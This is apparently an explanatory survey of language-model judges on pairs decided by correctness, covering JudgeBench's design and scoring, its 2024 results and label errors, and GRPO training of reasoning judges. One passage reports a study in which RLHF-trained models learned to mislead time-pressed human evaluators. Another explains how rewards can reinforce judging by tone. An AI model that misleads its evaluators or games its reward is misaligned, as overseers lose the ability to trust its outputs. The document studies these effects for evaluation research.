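# Reasoning, Tool-Using and Search-Using AI Judges on Comparisons Decided by Correctness

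## What are AI judges asked to do when only one answer is correct?

An AI judge is a language model used to decide which of several answers to a question is best, or to score a single answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic case as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the answer or answers to be judged, *C* is whatever comes with them (the question, perhaps a marking guide or a model solution), and *ŷ* is the verdict. The judge has only *x*, *C* and what it learned in training to work from, and much of the trouble with judges on hard questions comes from this limit.

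AI judges are given instructions in ordinary prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a typical example, in which the judge is told to analyze an answer step by step and then rate it from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". This is called pointwise judging, because the judge scores one answer on its own. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preference data, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise scores suit tasks where the score has to be meaningful without a comparison, such as marking a student's solution.

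Accuracy is one of three criteria in that prompt, which doesn't tell the model which should take priority. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that a judge ask first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style is good. If the question is the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question. The hard cases come at the second step, when both answers address the question and exactly one is objectively correct. These are called correctness-critical comparisons, and on the pairs that Tan and colleagues built, many strong models of 2024 did only slightly better than guessing.

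### Where the verdicts go

AI judges have three main uses. Researchers use them to rank models. Developers use them to pick the best of several samples. For example, a model might answer the same question sixteen times, and the judge chooses which answer the user gets. In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. The model whose answers the judge selects or rewards is called the policy.

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. In a ranking over thousands of questions, some of the errors cancel. In selection, a wrong verdict discards a correct answer that the policy had generated. In training, it makes the policy more likely to repeat the mistake.

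Reinforcement learning is the usual way of training on rewards. The policy writes an answer *y* to a question *x*, a function returns a reward *R*(*x*, *y*), and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, this raises the average of *R*(*x*, *y*) (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). A model that supplies *R* is called a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic RLHF recipe. Developers train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

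A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a checkable label. A program compares the final answer with a key, or runs the submitted code against tests, and the policy receives a reward if the check passes. The same method can train a judge, because a pair of answers with a known winner also has a checkable label. A judge isn't strictly necessary when a key exists, but is useful for questions without one. Researchers use correctness-critical comparisons as a stand-in for those questions by withholding the key from the judge.

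### Why human preference is a weak yardstick

The older way to test an AI judge is to see how often it agrees with people. This is reasonable for matters of taste, and Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. This test works much less well when checking an answer takes expertise or time.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in model outputs and another group rate the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and labeled a subset of the outputs themselves. Compared with these labels, crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the output was assertive. The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard,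 but later work also suggests that people miss factual errors. At Apple, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted factual errors in one of two long answers and asked people to choose between them. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of responses, annotators picked the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time. In medicine, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that laypeople rated AI answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

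Training on such preferences can make the errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. Evaluators misjudged 31–43% of outputs before RLHF, depending on the set-up, and 46–59% afterwards, though the outputs were barely more correct. In the worst set-up, evaluators chose between two options and did worse than chance. The policies had only about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, though tight limits are normal in paid annotation.

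Hiring experts helps less than one might hope if they are still asked which answer they prefer. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 comparisons on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Across the full dataset, the two experts on an item gave different verdicts half the time. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the researchers hired. Using only questions with an objectively correct answer removes that dependence but excludes all other questions.

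### One pair and three ways to fail

Take an invented question. A hospital stores a sample of iodine-131 with an activity of 800 megabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity). How much activity is left after 30 days? Two answers come back:

> **Answer A.** Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.02 days, so 30 days is 3.74 half-lives. The remaining activity is 800 × 0.5^3.74, or about 60 megabecquerels.

> **Answer B.** Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.02 days, so 30 days is 3.74 half-lives. The remaining activity is 800 × 0.5^3.74, or about 80 megabecquerels.

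Answer A is correct. The two answers match in style and length, and both final figures look plausible, since three half-lives would leave 100 megabecquerels and four would leave 50. The first way a judge can fail is by being unable to do the computation. Here, a judge that cannot work out 0.5^3.74 has no grounds for choosing between the answers.

The error could instead be in the half-life. If B gives it as 9.02 days, 30 days is 3.33 half-lives and about 80 megabecquerels remain. B reaches the same wrong figure as before, but every step follows from the previous one. Only a judge that has the true half-life can reject the answer, so a judge that fails here does so because it lacks that fact.

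The third failure is judging by presentation, which a judge may do even when it could check the fact and do the arithmetic. It may favor an answer for a confident closing sentence, a tidy heading or its position. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three judges reversed their verdicts on 23.7%, 24.5% and 44.6% of items. When only the required verdict format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 items. These results show how much a verdict can depend on things unrelated to the content, but they come from preference pairs, many of them presumably close calls, and the figures may not carry over to pairs with a correct answer.

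Any leading model of 2026 would get the iodine pair right. The example is easy so that readers can follow it, but a real test would use a contest problem or an obscure reference value instead. Real questions also tend to mix the first two demands. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions, including one on how a telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. To grade an answer, a judge has to know the accounting rule for low-value leases and then spread the payments over nine months of a two-year term.

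Krumdick and colleagues used these questions and 40 more in mathematics and reasoning to test whether judges can grade questions they cannot answer, and found that they mostly could not. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer, GPT-4o reached 0.78 on questions it had itself answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. Giving it an expert's solution raised its score on the others to 0.83. GPT-4o could evidently compare an answer with a correct solution, but on the hard questions it had none of its own to use. The model is from 2024, and newer ones can answer far more questions, but the same limit applies to those they cannot answer.

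### What different judges do with the pair

A scalar reward model gives each answer a number and writes no text. Developers usually make one from a language model. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), for example, the scoring part is a copy of a text-writing model with its text output layer replaced by a score output. Given the two iodine answers, a scalar reward model might return 2.31 for A and 2.34 for B. It can't write out the steps to calculate 0.5^3.74. The difference between the scores comes from patterns in the preferences it learned from, and the scores don't show which patterns those were.

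Generative reward models produce their signal by writing, which is how *RRC* (2026) separates them from scalar reward models. A plain generative judge writes a few sentences and then a choice. On the iodine pair, it may well write that both answers use the right half-life and formula, and then prefer B for being "clear and precise". Such an analysis helps only if it includes the check that decides which answer is correct, and a short comment can easily leave that check out.

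Reasoning judges write much more before they decide, either because developers trained them to or because the underlying model does so by default. In this technique, called chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, and each step can build on the earlier ones. With the first version of the pair, a reasoning judge can split the power into 0.5^3 (0.125) and 0.5^0.74 (about 0.6), multiply them to get 0.075, arrive at 60, and reject B. With the second version, it will notice that the half-lives differ, but it can rely only on memory to decide which one is correct.

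Krumdick and colleagues made judges write their own solution first and grade against it. For GPT-4o, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not. The error margins on the second pair of figures are wide, so the fall is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because a judge that has just written a wrong solution will tend to mark correct answers wrong. Later models reason at greater length than GPT-4o, which gives them more chances to correct their own mistakes.

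Tools give a judge information it cannot produce itself. You et al. distinguish two kinds of information that may be missing from the materials a judge is given. One is the state of something outside the text, such as the result of running a program, which requires execution. The other is facts the model never learned, which require retrieval. A judge that can use either method is a tool-using judge.

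A judge that runs code can decide the first iodine pair with one line of Python, which returns 59.8. On the second pair, the same line returns 59.8 with A's half-life and 79.8 with B's, so both answers pass. Running code checks that a calculation follows from its inputs, but here the error is in one of the half-lives used as input.

A search-using judge has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It looks up the half-life of iodine-131, finds 8.02 days, and rejects the second version of B. With the first version, the search confirms the half-life in both answers but doesn't check the arithmetic. The fact-checking tool of Findeis and colleagues follows the usual procedure. It splits an answer into separate factual statements, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. A language model then reads the search results and decides whether they support the statement,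 so a judge can find the right page and still misread it.

Neither tool directly addresses the third failure. A judge that has computed 59.8 has less reason to rely on tone or order, but it still has to run the right check and base its verdict on the result.

More reasoning, code execution and retrieval therefore address partly different faults, and a gain from one of them on mathematics is weak evidence that it will help with questions of fact. An evaluation should measure how far they close the gap on correctness-critical comparisons, singly or together, and weigh that against the resources they use and the new errors they introduce. It should also check whether a policy trained or selected with the better verdicts is correct more often.

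## How does JudgeBench measure a judge, and what does "near chance" mean?

Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench scores models' verdicts on pairs with a rule that is stricter on guessing than a plain count of correct verdicts. How close the 2024 models came to guessing therefore depends on the scoring rule.

### Building the pairs

Tan and colleagues made each pair from a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, both written by GPT-4o. They decided against pairing answers from different models because a weak model's mistakes can be easy to spot, models differ in style, and judges tend to favor answers that their own model wrote. They also reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will have trouble telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

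Tan and colleagues took the questions from existing tests with known answers. The general knowledge questions come from *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a set of 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. The logic puzzles and mathematics competition problems come from LiveBench, which adds new questions every month so that models are less likely to have trained on them. The programming problems come from LiveCodeBench, which takes them from coding contests.

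For its MMLU-Pro portion, JudgeBench drew 100 questions at random from each discipline and collected 7,000 answers from GPT-4o, five per question. It marked the answers against the key and dropped every question that GPT-4o had got right every time or wrong every time, which left 347 of the 1,400 questions. It then took 11 pairs of answers per discipline from those that remained.

If GPT-4o answers a question correctly with probability *q* on each try, the question passes this five-try filter with probability 1 − *q*⁵ − (1 − *q*)⁵. That is 94% when *q* is 0.5, 23% when *q* is 0.95 and 5% when *q* is 0.99. JudgeBench therefore consists largely of questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently.

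A program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. GPT-4o was told to end with its chosen letter repeated five times. On a question about jaw muscles it chose the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program found no valid answer. If a pair used that response as the "incorrect" one, its label would be false, and a judge could pick out the "incorrect" response by its odd ending. Tan and colleagues therefore had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, mark the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics answers again, with the correct answer provided, and discarded any answer where the two marks differed. They differed on 2.3% of answers to the MMLU-Pro questions.

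The result is 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Correct answers average 562 tokens (word fragments) and incorrect ones 561, so preferring longer answers does not help a judge.

An example of the difficulty is a pair of answers about how many bits a noisy channel can carry when its output power may not exceed 2 and the noise has power 1. The correct answer subtracts the noise power from the output power, which leaves a signal power of 1, and gets ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The incorrect answer treats 2 as the signal power and gets ½ log₂(1 + 2), or about 0.79 bits. Both answers use the right formula and are equally fluent. To choose correctly, a judge has to notice that the limit applies to the output power, not the signal power.

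That pair is in the knowledge category, but the error is one of reasoning, which is common. In a presentation on MMLU-Pro, Chen showed that experts attributed 39% of 120 GPT-4o errors on the test to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. A judge could therefore do much better on the "knowledge" pairs without knowing more facts.

Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, in place of GPT-4o. This gave a second set of 270 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 51 on reasoning, 34 on mathematics and 31 on coding.

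### What a guess earns

To control for order effects, Tan and colleagues show the judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A judge gets credit for a pair if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong, and so do two ties. The share of pairs that earn credit is the judge's position-consistent accuracy.

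A judge with no idea which answer is correct can score anywhere from 0% to 50% on average, depending on how it guesses. If it guesses at random in each order and cannot declare ties, it picks the correct answer twice with probability ½ × ½, and scores 25%. If it guesses once and keeps that answer in both orders, it scores 50%. If it always chooses whichever answer comes first, it picks the correct answer in only one of the two orders and scores 0%. If it chooses at random among "A", "B" and "tie" in each order, it earns credit in three of the nine possible combinations, or 33%.

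When asked only for a choice, Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%. When the prompt allowed ties, it declared a tie 618 times and scored 6.6%. Neither score means the model preferred wrong answers.

When Tan and colleagues describe a judge as close to random guessing, they mean close to 50%, but guessing scores 50% only if the guesses don't depend on the order of the responses. If a judge can decide a share *k* of the pairs and guesses on the rest with success rate *g*, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt. That score implies it could decide only about 2% of the pairs if its guesses stayed the same in both orders (*g* = 0.5), about 34% if it guessed independently for each order (*g* = 0.25), and 51% if position settled every guess (*g* = 0). The true share is probably between these extremes, so "near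 chance" understates what GPT-4o could do, though a judge that fails on half of all pairs is still a poor one.

Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so swapping the two answers doesn't change which one scores higher. A scalar reward model whose scores are unrelated to correctness will be right on about 50% of pairs, because its verdict is the same in both orders.

Requiring a judge to be right in both orders puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage against scalar reward models, which are unaffected by order. If a judge gets a share *c* of pairs right in both orders and reverses its verdict on a share *i*, its position-consistent accuracy is *c*, but its average accuracy when it sees each pair only once is *c* + *i*/2. Skywork built both kinds of judge on Llama 3.1 8B. The pairwise judge scored 53.4% and the reward model 62.3%. But the pairwise judge, which never declared a tie,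 reversed itself on 18.9% of pairs, so its average accuracy in a single order was 62.9%. The reward model's entire lead therefore comes from its immunity to order, which is a real advantage but doesn't show that it is better at recognizing correct answers.

Later papers don't all follow the original rule. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) bases its main comparison on the 350 GPT-4o pairs, with each pair shown in only one order. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) pools both sets and reports accuracy over all 620 pairs. Two published JudgeBench scores may therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the judges.

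### How precise the scores are

With only 350 pairs, the chance selection of questions can noticeably affect a judge's score. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is about twice that. For a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points on all 350 pairs (a margin of ±5.2), 4.0 points on the 154 knowledge pairs (±7.9) and 7.7 points on the 42 coding pairs (±15.1). A single coding pair changes the coding score by 2.4 points.

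The margins shrink at higher scores, to ±4.2 points for a score of 80% on the full set. They also overstate the uncertainty when two judges see the same pairs and mostly agree, because only the pairs that exactly one judge gets right affect the difference between their scores. If exactly one is right on a share *d* of the pairs, and the scores differ by *δ*, the standard error of the difference is √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*). For two judges that Li and colleagues compared, *d* was 69 of 350 pairs and *δ* was 14.6 points, which gives a margin of about ±4.4 points. A gain of two or three points on JudgeBench would mean little unless the judges had very high agreement.

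Tan and colleagues tested whether the set was large enough by expanding the knowledge part from 154 to 770 pairs and rerunning six models. The ranking stayed the same, but individual scores moved by up to 4.3 points. GPT-4o trailed Llama 3.1 70B by 0.6 points on the original pairs and by 6.1 on the larger set. The small set is therefore a poor guide to the distance between models with neighboring ranks.

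### The results of 2024

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with two prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a choice and forbade any explanation. The other, which they adapted from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, told the model to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and then decide. The table gives these results and some of the others, as percentages.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
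|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of pairs* | 154 | 98 | 56 | 42 | 350 |
| *95% margin for a score near 50%* | ±7.9 | ±9.9 | ±13.1 | ±15.1 | ±5.2 |
| GPT-4o, choice only | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, own answer first | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own answer first | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| ChatEval (two GPT-4o agents in discussion) | 32.5 | 31.6 | 44.6 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
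| Prometheus 2 8x7B, fine-tuned judge | 41.6 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 40.3 |
| Skywork 70B, fine-tuned judge | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Skywork 27B, scalar reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GRM-Gemma 2B, scalar reward model | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

GPT-4o scored 5.7 points higher, or 20 more pairs, when it wrote an answer before judging. It gained on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but lost one pair on coding.

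Ten of the judges were existing models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on example verdicts. Eight of the ten scored between 13% and 40%. Much of the reason for these low scores was mechanical. PandaLM and the JudgeLM models could take in only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues often had to cut off the beginning of both answers. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of 700 comparisons. JudgeLM-7B, which scored 25.1%, gave inconsistent verdicts across the two answer orders on 59.7% of pairs. The scores are evidence that these judges were unusable on long, hard answers, but they are weak evidence on whether fine-tuning harms judgment. The two Skywork judges outscored the Llama models they were built on, by 12.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 70 billion.

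All five scalar reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the top of that range. Leading reward models had scored up to 97% on the mathematics and code pairs of RewardBench, an older benchmark. Tan and colleagues attributed those higher scores to training data that overlapped with the test.

GRM-Gemma, a reward model with two billion parameters, slightly outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on college-level knowledge, which is probably the most surprising result. Greater knowledge of law and chemistry is an unlikely explanation. GRM-Gemma benefited from being unaffected by the order of the answers, and GPT-4o's incorrect answers may also contain signs of uncertainty that a reward model can learn to detect. If so, matching the two answers for length and source still leaves cues other than correctness.

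A single chance level would be misleading for the coding column, because different kinds of judge earn their scores differently. Four of the five reward models got exactly 50.0% there, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging in both orders, got 26.2%. Both results are about what guessing would produce.

### Hard for whom?

The GPT-4o pairs use only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, so they are hard for GPT-4o by design. The pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much this matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's.

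GPT-4o scored 2.7 points lower on the Claude set than on the GPT-4o set, and Claude scored 19.5 points lower. If the Claude pairs were simply harder for everyone, both models should have lost about the same amount, so around 17 points of Claude's drop seem specific to judging its own answers. This estimate is uncertain because the sets differ in their mix of subjects, with knowledge pairs making up 57% of the Claude set and 44% of the GPT-4o set. But that modest difference is unlikely to explain why Claude went from 7.7 points ahead of GPT-4o to 9.1 points behind.

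Tan and colleagues point out that GPT-4o did no better on Claude's pairs than on its own, although it had no disadvantage there. They conclude that Claude was the stronger reasoner and wrote pairs that were harder to tell apart. The questions a stronger model answers inconsistently are harder, so running the same procedure with a better model produces a harder test.

The gap found in 2024 therefore depends on the models of that year. Later models can correctly answer many of the questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently every time they are asked, so they can judge those pairs by solving the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% in Li and colleagues' single-order test, which shows that the original pairs are now mostly easy for the best models. The score doesn't measure how well GPT-6 Astra can tell its own correct answers from its mistakes on questions it answers inconsistently. Developers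 who use a model to judge its own samples during training face those questions, and they would learn more from new pairs written by the current model.

### Solving and judging

Tan and colleagues tested whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. They had four models solve the underlying questions and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. Checking ought to be easier, because the judge sees two candidate answers and only needs to reject one.

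| Model | All: solver / judge | Mathematics: solver / judge | Coding: solver / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

(For Llama as a solver, the published table has 67.9% under reasoning and 63.3% under mathematics. No whole number out of 98 reasoning pairs gives 67.9%, while 38 out of 56 mathematics pairs does, so the two figures have evidently changed places. The table here uses the corrected one.)

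Overall, the two scores are nearly equal for three of the four models. Tan and colleagues infer that a model's ability to judge answers is closely tied to its ability to solve the problems. This fits what Krumdick and colleagues found, that GPT-4o graded far better on questions it could answer.

Equal totals are weaker evidence than they appear, though. A model could solve one half of the questions and judge the other half correctly, and the totals would match. GPT-4o's solver score also had to fall somewhere in the middle, because the filter removed every question it always or never got right. The two tasks also have different chance levels. A guess rarely solves a coding problem or a question with ten options, but it often picks the correct answer from two.

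The differences between subjects are more informative. In mathematics every model did better as a judge than as a solver, by 16 points for GPT-4o and 27 for Gemini, though Llama's corrected lead is only one pair. In coding every model did worse as a judge, by between 14 and 38 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that mathematical mistakes are easier to spot than errors in code. Part of the gap in coding comes from the scoring, because a solver needs to succeed only once, while a judge must give consistent verdicts when the two answers are shown in both orders. The samples are also small, and the four models were tested on the same 42 problems, so their results aren't independent.

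Still, there is good reason to expect a deficit in coding. A judge that has solved a mathematics problem can compare its final number with the two candidates' answers. Writing a working program helps a judge much less, because two correct programs may look nothing alike. The judge still has to trace each candidate by hand to find the input on which one fails, whereas a solver's program is run against the tests.

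### Wrong labels and the ceiling

JudgeBench takes its labels from the answer keys of its source tests, and answer keys contain mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a test question can be invalid: its wording is ambiguous, its key is wrong, or the grading program misreads correct answers. Even a few invalid questions can change how models rank. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared before the test was revised, and second from the top afterwards.

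The knowledge pairs are the most likely to have bad labels. MMLU-Pro is based on an older test, MMLU, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, including 57% of the virology questions examined. These rates don't carry over directly to MMLU-Pro, because experts reviewed its questions in two rounds, using strong AI models in the second to find suspect items.

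JudgeBench's filter should remove some questions with plain errors in the answer key but let ambiguous questions through. If the key is wrong and GPT-4o consistently gives the true answer, all its responses count as wrong and the filter drops the question. When two options are both defensible, GPT-4o may well alternate between them, which makes the question look like an ideal hard case.

The audit by Li and colleagues found roughly that pattern. They compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities and writes no text, and collected the 84 JudgeBench pairs where at least one of the two disagreed with the label. A member of their team examined each pair without seeing the label or the verdicts. An AI model then made a second pass, and an author settled the pairs where the two passes differed. The final human review confirmed the label on 61 pairs, overturned it on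 2 and was inconclusive on 21, because both answers seemed acceptable, neither did, or the reviewer couldn't tell.

On the 24 of 350 pairs where GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, however, the reviewers confirmed the label on only 5, sided with GPT-6 Astra on 2 and reached no decision on 17. Most of the gap between its 93% score and 100% may therefore come from pairs with no clear winner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was limited because the reviewers belonged to the research team and the sample was not random. The reviewers checked only seven of the pairs that both judges got right and found two of them indecisive, so some of the apparent successes may also be pairs with no clear winner.

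Later users probably still work with the original labels. The copy on the dataset page of ScalerLab, the group behind JudgeBench, was last updated on 9 October 2024.

Bad labels can't explain the weak results of 2024. If 5% of labels were reversed, a judge that actually picked the correct answer 57% of the time would score 56.3%, and a perfect judge would score 95%. Such errors barely change scores near chance but lower the highest scores by several points, so a difference of two or three points between leading judges could come entirely from disputed pairs.

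## How are judges trained to reason before they decide?

GPT-4o gained 5.7 points on JudgeBench when prompted to answer the question before judging. Developers can also train a judge so that its reasoning leads to a correct verdict more often. A labeled pair shows which answer is better but doesn't include the reasoning behind that verdict, so many earlier judges learned by imitating analyses written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only the label, because the judge writes its own reasoning.

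### One training step

Take the first iodine pair again, in which answer A correctly gives 60 megabecquerels and answer B gives 80. The judge receives the question and both answers, with instructions to reason first and end with "A" or "B". The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the judge do this several times on the same input. Here are five invented outputs:

| Output | Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
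|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works out 0.5^3.74 as 0.075 and gets 60 | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | Does the same calculation with logarithms | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | Calculates nothing and finds A "better explained" | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | Splits the power correctly, but takes 0.5^0.74 as 0.8 and gets 80 | B | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | Calculates nothing and finds B "more confident" | B | 0 | −1.22 |

A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group, which gives the output's advantage:

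*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With three correct verdicts out of five, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. Each correct output gets an advantage of 0.4/0.49 = +0.82, and each wrong one gets −0.6/0.49 = −1.22. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula removes the effect of shifting or rescaling the rewards. The advantages depend only on *p*, the share of correct verdicts. Correct outputs get √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and wrong ones get −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a single correct verdict among five gets +2.

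If all five verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of groups with zero advantages when a judge's scores are used to train another model. Such groups also occur when the judge itself is being trained. The judge therefore learns mostly from pairs on which its verdicts are inconsistent. Similarly, JudgeBench's filter kept questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently across five tries.

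The last step is to update the judge. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the full objective. For each token, let *ρ* be its probability under the updated judge divided by its probability under the judge that wrote the output. The token contributes the smaller of *ρÂ* and clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*Â*, where "clip" keeps *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. With *ε* set to 0.2, as in the paper, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a token in output 1 once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down the probability of a token in output 4 once it has fallen by 20%. A separate penalty grows as the judge moves further from the model it started as. The updated judge then writes outputs for the next batch of pairs.

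Every token in an output receives the same advantage. Output 3 therefore gets as much credit as output 1. Output 4 made only one slip in a sound method, but it is penalized as much as output 5. Over thousands of pairs, training should still favor calculating over judging by tone, because calculating leads to the correct verdict more often. But when the judge cannot solve a pair, about half its guesses are right, and training reinforces whatever reasoning preceded those correct guesses. This problem is much smaller when a model trains on solving mathematics problems, because a guess is rarely rewarded there.

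### The recipes and their labels

Several projects from 2025 use this step or a similar one. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta on synthetic pairs. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a family of judges (RRM) that learn without example reasoning. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small judges to give scores. RM-R1 is trained by imitation before reinforcement learning. EvalPlanner, from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), came slightly earlier and uses a different algorithm.

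| Judge | Base models | Training data | Input and output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | Two answers in, a choice out; a variant scores one answer from 0 to 10 | 1 if correct, otherwise 0; a variant pays only if both orders are correct |
| RRM | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B to 32B | About 420,000 pairs | Two answers in, a choice out, no ties | +1 if correct, otherwise −1 |
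| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | 100,000 examples labeled by GPT-4 | Two answers in, two scores from 1 to 10 out | −2.5 to +4.2, for format, ranking and closeness to GPT-4's scores |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; DeepSeek-distilled versions of the same sizes | 8,700 pieces of reasoning to imitate, then 64,000 pairs | Two answers in, a choice out | +1 if correct, otherwise −1 |
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.3 70B | The same 22,000 pairs as J1 | Two answers in; a plan, its execution and a choice out | Correct outputs preferred to wrong ones |

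The reward can only be as good as the label. J1 and EvalPlanner use 4,141 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and pair a solution that reaches the right answer with one that doesn't. Another 17,588 requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and have no answer key. To create a label without one, a model alters each request and answers the altered version, and that answer counts as the worse response to the original. Such an answer usually loses because it misses the point of the original request, so only the MATH pairs, about a fifth of the total, are comparisons decided by correctness.

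RRM's developers made far more of these pairs, 180,000 in all, by having small models answer questions with known solutions and matching correct answers with incorrect ones. But the pairs had limited influence on the finished judges. They made up only one in eight of RRM-32B's training examples and none of RRM-7B's. The rest were mostly preference data, including a set that GPT-4o had labeled.

JudgeLRM's training relies throughout on GPT-4, which supplied the scores the judge learns to match. The judge earns 1 point for correct formatting, 2 for ranking the answers as GPT-4 did (or −1.5 if it doesn't), up to 1 for matching the scores, and 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 5, a judge that gives 7 and 5 earns 3.6, and one that gives 9 and 5 earns 3.8, although both are off by one point. The scheme therefore slightly favors overstating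 a difference. The 7B judge's F1 score (a measure of agreement) against human labels fell from 75.1 to 70.4 without the last two rewards, and to 71.3 with a bonus for longer reasoning.

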